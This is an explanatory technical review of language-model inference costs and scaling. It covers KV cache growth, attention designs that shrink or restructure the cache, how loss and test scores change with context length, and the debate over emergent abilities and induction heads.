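Serving many users together, called batching, lowers the context length at which the caches outgrow the parameters. The server reads the parameters once per step for the whole group, but it has to read each user's cache separately. With 32 users, the caches together outgrow the parameters when each user's context reaches 13,400 tokens. At short context lengths, writing one token for each of the 32 users requires reading little more than 140 GB, or about 4.4 GB per token. With 128,000 tokens of context per user, the same step requires reading 1,482 GB, or 46 GB per token.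 Batching is the main way to make decode efficient, but it loses most of its effect at long context lengths.

These crossings, where the cost curve bends, depend only on the numbers of layers, heads, parameters and users and on the storage format, not on what the model can do. Llama-3-70B with random parameters would have the same crossings. For a single model, a power law fitted to prefill compute against prompt length would have an exponent of about 1.09 near 10,000 tokens, 1.55 near 128,000 and 1.90 near a million. If users start sending 200,000-token documents to a new, more capable model, its cost per answer will rise steeply, as the old model's would have with the same documents.

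Qiang and colleagues found that attention, which reads the cache, took 84.7% of the time between output tokens for Llama-3.1-8B at a context of 128,000 tokens, and 97.9% at a million. For eight simultaneous requests, they put the cache at 128 GB at the shorter length and 1 TB at the longer, or 8 and 64 times the size of the parameters. Singh's formula gives cache reads as about 90% of memory traffic at the shorter length and 99% at the longer for eight requests, compared with 52% and 90% for one. The reported shares of time are therefore closer to what would be expected on a busy server than with a single user.

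The crossover also affects how much a server gains from compressing the cache. Storing each number in 2 bits instead of 16 makes the cache eight times smaller, but the server still has to read the parameters. Under Singh's formula, one user of Llama-3-70B with 128,000 tokens gets a speedup of only 1.25 times. The speedup is 1.91 times at 512,000 tokens, and 4.82 times for 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. These are upper limits because they ignore the work of unpacking the compressed numbers.

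Another approach is to store fewer tokens. In *KV Admission*, Huang, Hsiu and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on network to predict which tokens would be useful later. They kept all tokens in a short window of recent text, but only the ones predicted to be useful from before it. On Llama-3.1-8B and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this cut memory use by 36% to 69% and made decoding 1.59 to 2.63 times faster, with little loss of accuracy on their tests. Any such method risks discarding a token that a later question depends on.

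### Designs that shrink the cache

Model designers can also make the cache smaller from the start. In the original multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention, used in Llama-3-70B, shares one set among a group of query heads. Without sharing, Llama-3-70B's cache for 128,000 tokens would be eight times larger, at 336 GB. Sharing leaves the attention FLOP unchanged, because each of the 64 query heads still makes its own comparisons.

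Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. The figures below for the first three models come from Singh. The last row comes from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and leaves out a small store of recent tokens that does not grow with the context.

| Model | Design | Cache per token (bytes) | At 128,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
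|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Multi-head | 819,200 | 105 GB | 819 GB |
| Llama-3-70B | Grouped-query | 327,680 | 42 GB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Latent | 69,120 | 8.8 GB | 69 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed and shared across layers | 890 | 0.11 GB | 0.89 GB |

The last two columns use the formula even where the model does not accept a context that long. In every row, the cache still grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Reducing the cache from 327,680 bytes per token to 890 moves the crossover to a much longer context but does not remove it.

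### Fewer heads and a larger model

Developers usually choose the number of attention heads so that heads times head dimension equals the model's width. In *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) dropped this convention and looked for the design that needs the least compute and memory at a given context length. They split the compute and memory used in inference into a fixed part set by the number of parameters and a part that grows with context. The growing part depends on the number of query heads for FLOPs and the number of KV heads for memory.

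At 128,000 tokens, halving the query heads of Llama-3-70B would save about 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, enough to run another 84 billion parameters. To see whether trading heads for parameters is worthwhile, Chen and colleagues measured how much each change affects the loss. For each of 21 combinations of query and KV heads, they trained models of 3 million to 1.2 billion parameters and fitted the losses with a power law that levels off at a floor. They used each curve to estimate the smallest model that would reach a target loss, then picked the combination that needed the fewest resources to run.

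For a context of 128,000 tokens, the best choice was a larger model with fewer attention heads, which matched the loss of a model with Llama-3's head layout using less than half the memory and FLOPs. To save compute, the models were trained at 8,000 tokens and the results extrapolated, after a check that context length affected loss in much the same way across model sizes and head layouts. Nobody can tell from models of 1.2 billion parameters whether the saving would be as large at 70 billion, where attention takes a smaller share of the memory and compute at any given length. Models with equal loss may also differ in how well they find a particular detail in a long text.

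### Designs that change the growth rate

Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens each new token attends to. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a small component called the lightning indexer first gives every earlier token a rough score, using fewer heads and lower-precision numbers than the main attention. The main attention then processes only the highest-scoring tokens. If Llama-3-70B attended to 2,048 tokens this way, its main attention would take 5.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per token at any length, about 490 times less than full attention at a million tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token for each new one, so its total work grows with the square of the length. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes this extra computation as modest because the indexer works with much shorter lists of numbers. The full cache also has to stay available, since any token might be selected later.

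DeepSeek's next models also compress the cache along the length of the text. Some layers merge each group of neighboring tokens into one entry and attend to only some of the entries, while others merge much larger groups and attend to every entry (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token of V3.2 and 10% of its cache, while the smaller V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. The FLOP figures combine several changes. They give lower-precision operations less weight, and V4-Flash also has only 13 billion active parameters per token, against 49 billion for V4-Pro.

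DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash goes further by letting several layers share one cache and storing its entries in 4 bits. The keys and values for the upper 20 layers come from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens can skip much of the upper half of the network. The model uses 8 billion active parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, which suits AI agents because they read far more than they write. According to DeepSeek, increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the model's decode FLOP by only a quarter, again with lower-precision operations discounted. The same increase multiplies Llama-3-70B's decode FLOP by about 18.

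DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash also performs better overall than V4-Flash. This shows that a strong model can work with a very small cache. But the newer model also has 552 billion parameters in its main network, up from 284 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the compression reduces performance.

Linear attention eliminates this growth by replacing the cache with a fixed-size table, which the model updates after every token. Each new token then takes the same amount of compute and memory however long the text is. But a fixed-size table can hold only a limited amount of detail. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that basic linear attention retrieves information from long texts less well than standard attention, and that recent models such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 therefore mix linear and standard attention layers.

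Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Its developers found that this ratio gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency, according to *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026). Only a quarter of the layers use full attention, so the KV cache is about 75% smaller, but it still grows with every token.

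*Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites 1.84 milliseconds per output token for Kimi Linear at a context of a million tokens, against 11.48 for a model with latent attention, which makes Kimi Linear just over six times faster. Its cache is a quarter the size, which can reduce memory traffic by at most a factor of four, so the rest of the speedup must come from something else, perhaps from fitting more requests into memory together.

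### Why developers extend the window late

Training on long sequences is expensive for the same reason as prefill. The backward pass takes twice the compute of the forward pass for attention too, so the average attention cost per training token is 6 × layers × width × sequence length. Dividing by the 6N FLOP for the parameters gives the ratio

attention / parameters = layers × width × sequence length / N

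In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) studied versions of Meta's Llama-2 with longer context windows. The 13-billion-parameter model has 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and 12.7 billion parameters outside its embeddings. Meta trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens, where the ratio of context-dependent attention compute to parameter compute is only 0.07. At 131,072 tokens (a "128k" window), the ratio is 2.1, and each training token takes almost three times as much compute as at 4,096.

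Developers therefore do most of the training on short sequences and extend the window at the end. The method in this case, YaRN, briefly continues training on longer texts. The extension to 128k took 400 updates with 64 sequences each, or 3.36 billion tokens, after pretraining on 2 trillion tokens. Montgomery and colleagues count the compute as 6ND, which understates the already small amount used for the extension because it omits attention. The last column below adds attention using the ratio above.

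| Training of Llama-2-13B | Compute by 6ND (FLOP) | Compute with attention (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens at 4k | 1.52 × 10²³ | 1.62 × 10²³ |
| Extension to 128k | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Extension as a share of pretraining | 0.17% | 0.49% |
| 2 trillion tokens, all at 128k | 1.52 × 10²³ | 4.74 × 10²³ |

The 6ND count leaves out about two thirds of the compute for the extension, although even the full figure is only half a percent of pretraining compute. In the last row, training at 128k from the start takes the same compute as training at 4k by 6ND, but by the full count it would take an extra 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice the original compute. Neither column includes the extra chip memory that long sequences use during training.

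Extending a model's context window also doesn't guarantee that the model can use all of it. On RULER, a set of retrieval tests, the 13B model with the 128k window scored 82% at 4k tokens but only 16% at 128k.

Sparse attention weakens the case for waiting until later in training to use long sequences, because it removes most of the extra compute they require. DeepSeek added sparse attention to V3.2 by further training an existing model. The company trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention and sequences of 64,000 tokens from the start of pretraining.

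## How much does a model gain from a longer context?

Each token added to the context usually improves a model's predictions slightly less than the one before. Published loss curves follow a power law in context length, so each doubling of the context removes the same fraction of the loss that more context could still eliminate. Gains on tests are less regular, as some scores level off after a handful of examples and many models answer reliably over only a small part of the context window they accept.

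### Loss by position

A model has no context when it predicts the first token of a text and 999 tokens of context when it predicts the thousandth. Averaging the loss separately at each position therefore shows how loss changes with the amount of context. Kaplan and colleagues did this for models with a window of 1,024 tokens and found that loss fell roughly as a power law in position. Loss fell faster over the early tokens in larger models. During training, models learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones. The power law might come from language itself or from the way transformers learn, but these experiments were not enough to determine which.

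Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, took the curve to 32,768 tokens. They trained Meta's Llama 2 models on another 400 billion tokens in long sequences and fitted the validation loss with

L(c) = (α/c)^β + γ

where c is the context length and each model size has its own α, β and γ. Here γ is the loss that a model of that size would reach with unlimited context, so it differs from the loss floor E. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the context multiplied the excess over γ by about 0.7, so β was about 0.51. Larger models had a larger β.

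Suppose, for illustration, that this excess is 0.10 nats at 4,096 tokens. It would then fall to 0.070 at 8,192 tokens, 0.049 at 16,384 and 0.034 at 32,768. Extending the context eightfold would gain 0.066 nats, and extending it further could gain at most another 0.034. The exponent is much larger than the one for training compute, which is about 0.18, but it applies only to the part of the loss that more context can remove.

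### What the statistics of text imply

More recently, researchers have tried to derive these curves from the statistics of language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts with the loss of a model that sees no context, then adds the change in loss from each successive token of context. Its main hypothesis is that the entropy, or unpredictability, of the next token falls toward a limit as a power law in the number of earlier tokens.

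In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) measured how much the first half of a text helps predict the second. The mutual information between a first half X and a second half Y is H(Y) − H(Y|X), the number of nats by which knowing X reduces an ideal predictor's total error on Y. They used Llama 3.1 405B in place of the ideal predictor and compared the log-probability it gave the second half with and without the first. On Wikipedia and on books published before 1919, mutual information grew as a power of the text's length over thousands of tokens. Earlier estimates of the exponent range from about 0.5, based on samples of up to 100 characters, to 0.95, based on compression programs run on millions of tokens.

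This power law and the one for loss are closely related. If the ideal loss at position n is h + k/n^b, with b between zero and one, adding up the loss over each half of a text of length L shows that the mutual information between the halves grows as L^(1−b). The b of 0.51 from Llama 2 70B would give an exponent of 0.49, so a text eight times longer would have about 2.8 times as much information shared between its halves, or about a third as much per token. This is only a rough check, since a real model may use distant text less well than an ideal predictor.

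A model can use the first half of a text only through what it has stored. From this, Chen and colleagues prove that the stored state must grow at least as fast as the mutual information between the halves if a model is to capture these dependencies at every length. A KV cache grows fast enough. The table in pure linear attention has a fixed size, so it must eventually be too small as the text gets longer, although a large enough table could handle any given length. Even a model with enough room for the information may fail to find it.

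### When more context raises the loss

In *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that a longer context can also make a model worse. They divide the loss into two parts. The Bayes risk is the loss of an ideal predictor that sees l tokens, and it falls as l grows, roughly as C₀ + C/l^γ. The approximation loss is the gap between that ideal predictor and the trained model. It rises with l because a longer context contains more complex patterns that the model has to learn from the same amount of data. The best context length is where one more token would lower the Bayes risk by as much as it raised the approximation loss.

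More training data reduces the approximation loss, so it increases the best context length. Suppose the approximation loss is B·l^δ/D^α. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero then gives a best length proportional to D^(α/(γ+δ)). With invented exponents of γ = δ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, ten times the data would double the best length.

To test the argument, Shi and colleagues trained small six-layer models on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text at several context lengths, stopping each run when its validation loss began to rise. Each dataset had a best context length, which was longer for larger datasets. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper, summarizes the result as a bound that training data places on the optimal context length. The evidence for this bound comes from very small runs. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2,700 times as much text as the largest run used,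 and the extended Llama 2 models were still improving at a context length of 32,768 tokens, so any best length for them is longer than that.

A trained model can also have a best context length. Shi and colleagues hid part of the prompt from Qwen3 models on RULER, the set of retrieval tests, and most of the models did best at an intermediate length on three of its subtasks. They also varied the likely position of the answer in a question-answering task, and the best length was shorter when the answer was usually near the end of the prompt.

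### Why loss can hide poor retrieval

A model can predict most tokens from nearby text, so it can have a low average loss while making little use of distant text. Xiong and colleagues first kept Llama 2's original position encoding, which gives the model each token's position. Even after long training, the model could not use text effectively beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. They tested this by asking it to repeat the first sentence of its prompt. A small change to the encoding removed this limit, but on samples of 32,768 tokens it lowered perplexity on books only from 6.548 to 6.323, a drop of 0.035 nats in loss. On general web text the difference was 0.005 nats.

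*Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (2024) reports a similar mismatch, in which two mixtures of training text gave similar loss but substantially different retrieval performance. One response is LongPPL, a metric that measures perplexity only on tokens that depend on distant text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits the form aN^(−α) + bD^(−β) twice for each model design, once to ordinary loss on web text and once to the logarithm of LongPPL on government reports. Each fit has its own constants, so a design can improve quickly on one measure and slowly on the other as the model grows.

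### A formula for test scores

Montgomery and colleagues set out to predict test scores directly from training compute C and prompt length n. Their formula is

score = [1 − exp(−A(C/Cᶜ)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/nᶜ)^β)] × penalty

The superscript c is a label, not an exponent. Each bracket rises from zero toward one as its resource grows. The formula multiplies the brackets because extra context helps only if the model is good enough to use it, and a better model still needs information. The penalty drops from one to zero when the prompt exceeds the context window. As printed, it is a sigmoid of prompt length minus window length, which would normally rise at that point, so the fit presumably used the opposite sign.

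The data come from 12 checkpoints, which are versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B with six context windows each, from 4k to 128k tokens (1k is 1,024 tokens). The team asked 6,550 questions at ten prompt lengths, which it counts as 65,500 test items. They lengthened the prompts by adding up to 511 solved examples. The scores below are for the 13B model with the 128k window. They show the share of correct answers or, for translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

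| Solved examples in the prompt | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.480 | 0.101 |
| 1 | 0.108 | 0.578 | 0.145 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.636 | 0.155 |
| 15 | 0.157 | 0.628 | 0.163 |
| 63 | 0.174 | 0.634 | 0.163 |
| 511 | 0.153 | 0.612 | 0.154 |

Common-sense scores peaked at three examples, while arithmetic scores kept rising up to 63 examples. The experiment measures what a model gains from more demonstrations of a task, which may differ from what it gains from a long report or a large codebase.

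The formula's mean error was 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation. All three are small in absolute terms, but no arithmetic score exceeded 0.174. When Montgomery and colleagues refitted the formula without any prompts over 10,000 tokens, it predicted the omitted scores with mean errors of 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006 respectively. Most scores had levelled off by 10,000 tokens, so this was an easier test than the range of lengths suggests.

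### How far the formula reaches

The fit covers only two levels of compute, 7.8 × 10²² and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, because extending the window added very little compute. The compute bracket has two adjustable quantities, so it can match both levels whatever the true shape of the curve elsewhere. Testing that shape requires models outside the fit. Montgomery and colleagues tested five, and the table gives each model's measured score minus its predicted score.

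| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 × 10²² | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 3.8 × 10²² | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0 × 10²³ | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2 × 10²³ | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |

The abstract claims generalization across three orders of magnitude in training compute, and Qiu repeats the figure, but the models in the table span a factor of 83, just under two orders of magnitude. The formula did best on Llama-2-70B, which belongs to the same family as the models in the fit. For Gemma-2-2B, it predicts a common-sense score of about 0.38, but the model scored about 0.64. The model's arithmetic error of 0.066 is also large relative to the predicted score, which was at most 0.10. Gemma and Qwen models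 differ from Llama 2 in training data and design, and compute alone does not capture those differences.

The fit cannot determine nᶜ, even though Qiu's description of "a task-dependent characteristic context length" suggests that nᶜ marks the scale at which context matters. Because B(n/nᶜ)^β equals (B/(nᶜ)^β) × n^β, only the ratio B/(nᶜ)^β affects the prediction. For common sense, the published values are B = 96.31, nᶜ = 3,500 tokens and β = 1.12. Setting B to 1 and nᶜ to about 59 tokens, while keeping β the same, gives the same curve.

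The same problem affects A and Cᶜ. Several of the published constants lie close to the limits of Montgomery and colleagues' search, as would be expected if many combinations fitted equally well. For example, nᶜ for arithmetic is 1.3 × 10⁵, and the limit was 131,072. The length at which the context bracket reaches 63% of its maximum can still be determined. For common sense, it is 59 tokens, about the length of one question.

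### Accepted and usable length

Using data on models up to June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. To estimate how much of the window models could use, Epoch used two tests. Fiction.liveBench has questions about long stories, and MRCR requires a model to find a particular passage in a long conversation that contains similar ones. Epoch fitted a line to each model's accuracy against the logarithm of input length and used it to estimate the length at which accuracy would be 80%.

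| Model | Release | Context window (tokens) | Estimated length at 80% accuracy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,855 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,614 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,434 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 125,941 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 876,930 |

Llama 4 Scout accepted ten times as much text as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its estimated usable length was almost 1,900 times shorter. Epoch estimates that usable length grew over 250-fold in nine months, but comparing the best model in September 2024 with the best in June 2025 gives 128-fold growth. The trend is uncertain, and Epoch's 90% interval for annual growth is 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

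Individual estimates are also uncertain. Two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same March 2025 date in their names but differ ninefold. The figure of 876,930 tokens relies on extrapolation, since the stories in Fiction.liveBench are at most 192,000 tokens long. It also depends on the test's difficulty. Epoch used the version of MRCR with one distracting passage, but with seven, the same model exceeded 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

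A larger context window can change usable length very little, as shown by the RULER scores that Montgomery and colleagues collected for Llama-2-13B. The last column applies Epoch's criterion by interpolating between the scores at 4k and 8k.

| Context window | Score at 4k | Score at 8k | Score at 16k | Score at the window's limit | Length at 80% (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 87.0% | 62.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 5,000 |
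| 16k | 86.5% | 67.9% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 5,200 |
| 32k | 84.8% | 72.7% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 5,400 |
| 64k | 86.0% | 73.4% | 61.2% | 28.2% | 5,700 |
| 128k | 81.9% | 68.4% | 58.6% | 16.3% | 4,500 |

The window grows 16-fold down the table, but the length at which accuracy is 80% stays near 5,000 tokens. A longer window did help at lower levels of accuracy. At 16k tokens, the model with a 32k window scored 62.2%, while the one with a 16k window scored 39.2%, so a developer who needs a given length may do better to train well beyond it. These 2023 models were trained briefly to extend their windows, and later models with far more long-context training can do much better, as the Gemini and o3 estimates show.

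Long tasks are also difficult because the model's own earlier mistakes become part of its context. An Epoch AI essay on long-context inference describes Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Some went off course and lost large sums well before their context windows were full. According to the essay, much longer contexts could be valuable if models could use them. A million tokens holds only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, while 10 billion would hold about eight months, which might be enough for a model to learn a job from experience without changing its parameters.

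### Is there a critical context length?

None of the studies described here finds a context length at which an ability first appears. Shi and colleagues call the lengths at which performance is best "critical points", and the fit by Montgomery and colleagues does not determine its "characteristic" lengths.

RULER scores jump at the edge of the context window. On 8k prompts, Llama-2-13B scores 0% with its original 4k window and 62.5% after the window is extended to 8k. But this edge reflects the length of the training sequences, and brief further training moved it. A task can also have a minimum length because of where its evidence lies. A model that sees only the last 20,000 tokens of a report cannot answer a question whose answer appears only on the first page, however capable it is. To find a critical length for an ability, researchers would need to keep the necessary evidence in the context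 at every length, add relevant text in small steps, and check whether the score still jumped.

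## Does the loss curve bend when a new ability appears, or only the test score?

In the experiments published so far, scores on particular tests often jump while a model's average loss continues on its earlier trend. Some of these jumps come from marking answers as either right or wrong. Others remain when answers can earn partial credit, because models learn some skills abruptly. But most skills affect so few tokens that learning them barely changes the average loss. The clearest exception is a small bump in the loss very early in training.

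### The case for emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the examples that started the debate. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The table gives some of the paper's examples. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and chain of thought means prompting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

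| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appears | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written-out steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Math word problems with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
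| MMLU exam questions, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. PaLM later did better than chance without the design change they had suggested, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

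Wei and colleagues allow that the scale at which an ability appears may vary between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Models at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters to follow written instructions, but another team soon got similar behavior from a model with 11 billion.

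The graphs also have few points. The GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters differ more than 13-fold in training compute, so a score that seems to jump from one to the other may rise steadily across models of intermediate size.

### All-or-nothing scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, given that the earlier ones are right, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99.

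The next table shows how this turns a steady trend into a late rise. In its hypothetical example, the loss on the answer's tokens halves with every tenfold increase in training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss per answer token (nats) | p | Wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.80 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 10²¹ | 0.40 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 10²² | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
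| 10²³ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 61% |

The loss follows a single power law throughout, with an exponent of 0.30, and the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The share of fully correct answers stays near zero until 10²¹ FLOP and then climbs steeply. Small tests make this climb look more sudden than it is. At 10²⁰ FLOP the model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test.

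The point at which the ability seems to appear also depends on the answer's length. Under the same assumptions, a 20-token answer needs half the loss per token to reach the same score, which takes ten times the compute. This may partly explain why five-digit sums required a larger GPT-3 model than three-digit ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their argument in three ways. First, they rescored GPT-3 models on addition and multiplication (described in Stanford lecture slides, 2026). As they predicted, a jump appeared in accuracy but not in token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. Second, they confirmed two predictions about the choice of metric across BIG-Bench. Third, they produced jumps in image tasks where nobody had reported any, for instance by training networks to reconstruct pictures and scoring the results with a deliberately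 discontinuous measure.

Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this point. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell even among small models whose scores had not improved. But they also noted that several of the jumps in score came from classification tasks, where the model only picks one option, so small errors can't add up over a long answer.

Multiple-choice tasks can still have a hidden threshold, because the model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this with a continuous score Z for each question and a pass mark τ, so that accuracy is the probability that Z exceeds τ. How sudden the rise looks depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose Z rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in compute. If Z varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25, accuracy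 rises from 2% to 98% over a tenfold increase in compute. With a standard deviation of 1, the same rise takes a ten-thousandfold increase.

One objection in the Stanford slides is that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities, and another is that some benchmarks matter in their own right. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to the person who asked for it, so a rise in whole-answer accuracy is a real improvement for that person even when the model's predictions haven't changed suddenly.

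### Abilities that appear at a fixed loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss had nearly the same score on each of 12 tests, whatever their size. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same tokenizer and mix of English and Chinese text, so their losses are comparable.

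On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then gradually climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The 28 smaller runs all stayed close to chance on these four tests.

To test whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability that the models gave to the right option, also began to rise at a loss of about 2.2 nats. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Dividing probability equally among four options gives 0.75, while putting it all on a random option gives 1.5 on average. A model can therefore lower its Brier score to 0.75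 merely by spreading its probability more evenly. The Brier scores improved before the loss reached 2.2 nats, but they fell below 0.75 only once the loss was below that level.

For MMLU and C-Eval, this is good evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, because its solutions take several steps and Du and colleagues report only exact matches. The multiple-choice results might also partly reflect when models learn to answer in that format. Results on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, count against this explanation because scores rose from the start. Du and colleagues think RACE differs because its questions are easier.

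They write the score, with chance set to zero, as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. Substituting a scaling law for L converts the loss threshold into a compute threshold. Take the invented law used earlier to illustrate the basic formula, L = 1.5 + 100 · C^(−0.1). The loss reaches 2.2 when 100 · C^(−0.1) = 0.7, which happens at about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The exponent is 0.1 on both sides of that point, and only the score changes direction. A threshold of 2.1 would take 4.7 times as much compute, so anyone forecasting when an ability will appear needs to know the threshold precisely.

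These findings give some support to the idea behind OpenAI's perplexity proposal, that loss is a better guide to ability than size is. But the 2.2-nat figure applies only to the tokenizer and mix of text that Du and colleagues used.

### A bump early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that the arrival of one ability, in-context learning, does show in the overall loss. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It then stayed near that level for the rest of training, in models of many sizes.

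During the same stretch of training, the models formed induction heads, attention heads that use two steps to continue a repeated pattern.

1. A head in one layer copies information about each token into the token that follows it.
2. A head in a later layer uses this information to find an earlier place where the current token appeared. It attends to the token that came next there and raises the probability that the same token will follow again.

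After "Mrs Dursley" has appeared a few times in a text, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". In a passage from *Harry Potter*, this made the models better at predicting repeated names but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

One-layer models cannot combine two heads in this way, and they showed no bump and little in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer could do both steps, one-layer models gained in-context learning, and deeper models gained it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models greatly reduced their in-context learning. The evidence is weaker for large models, which had only about 15 saved copies per run and no removal tests.

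The change appeared in the ordinary training curve as a short stretch of faster improvement, the only interruption in the curve's steady flattening. Olsson and colleagues point out that abilities such as arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve". If one token in 100,000 depends on an ability, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats, the average loss falls by only 0.00003 nats.

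Even this bump would not normally change a scaling exponent. It appears when loss is plotted against tokens within a single run, while a scaling law is fitted to the final losses of many runs. The large models in the study passed the bump after 1% or 2% of their training. A law fitted to finished runs therefore covers only models with induction heads, unless some runs are very short or some models have a single layer.

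Smaller experiments have also found abrupt changes on continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several such measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped simultaneously during training. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2.4 million parameters on interleaved sequences of numbers. Each sequence had a label, and when the label reappeared, the model had to resume that sequence. It learned to continue a resumed sequence long before it learned to produce the first value from the label alone, although both were scored by squared error. In copies of OLMo, a public language model, saved during training, the second token of a translation also became accurate well before the first.

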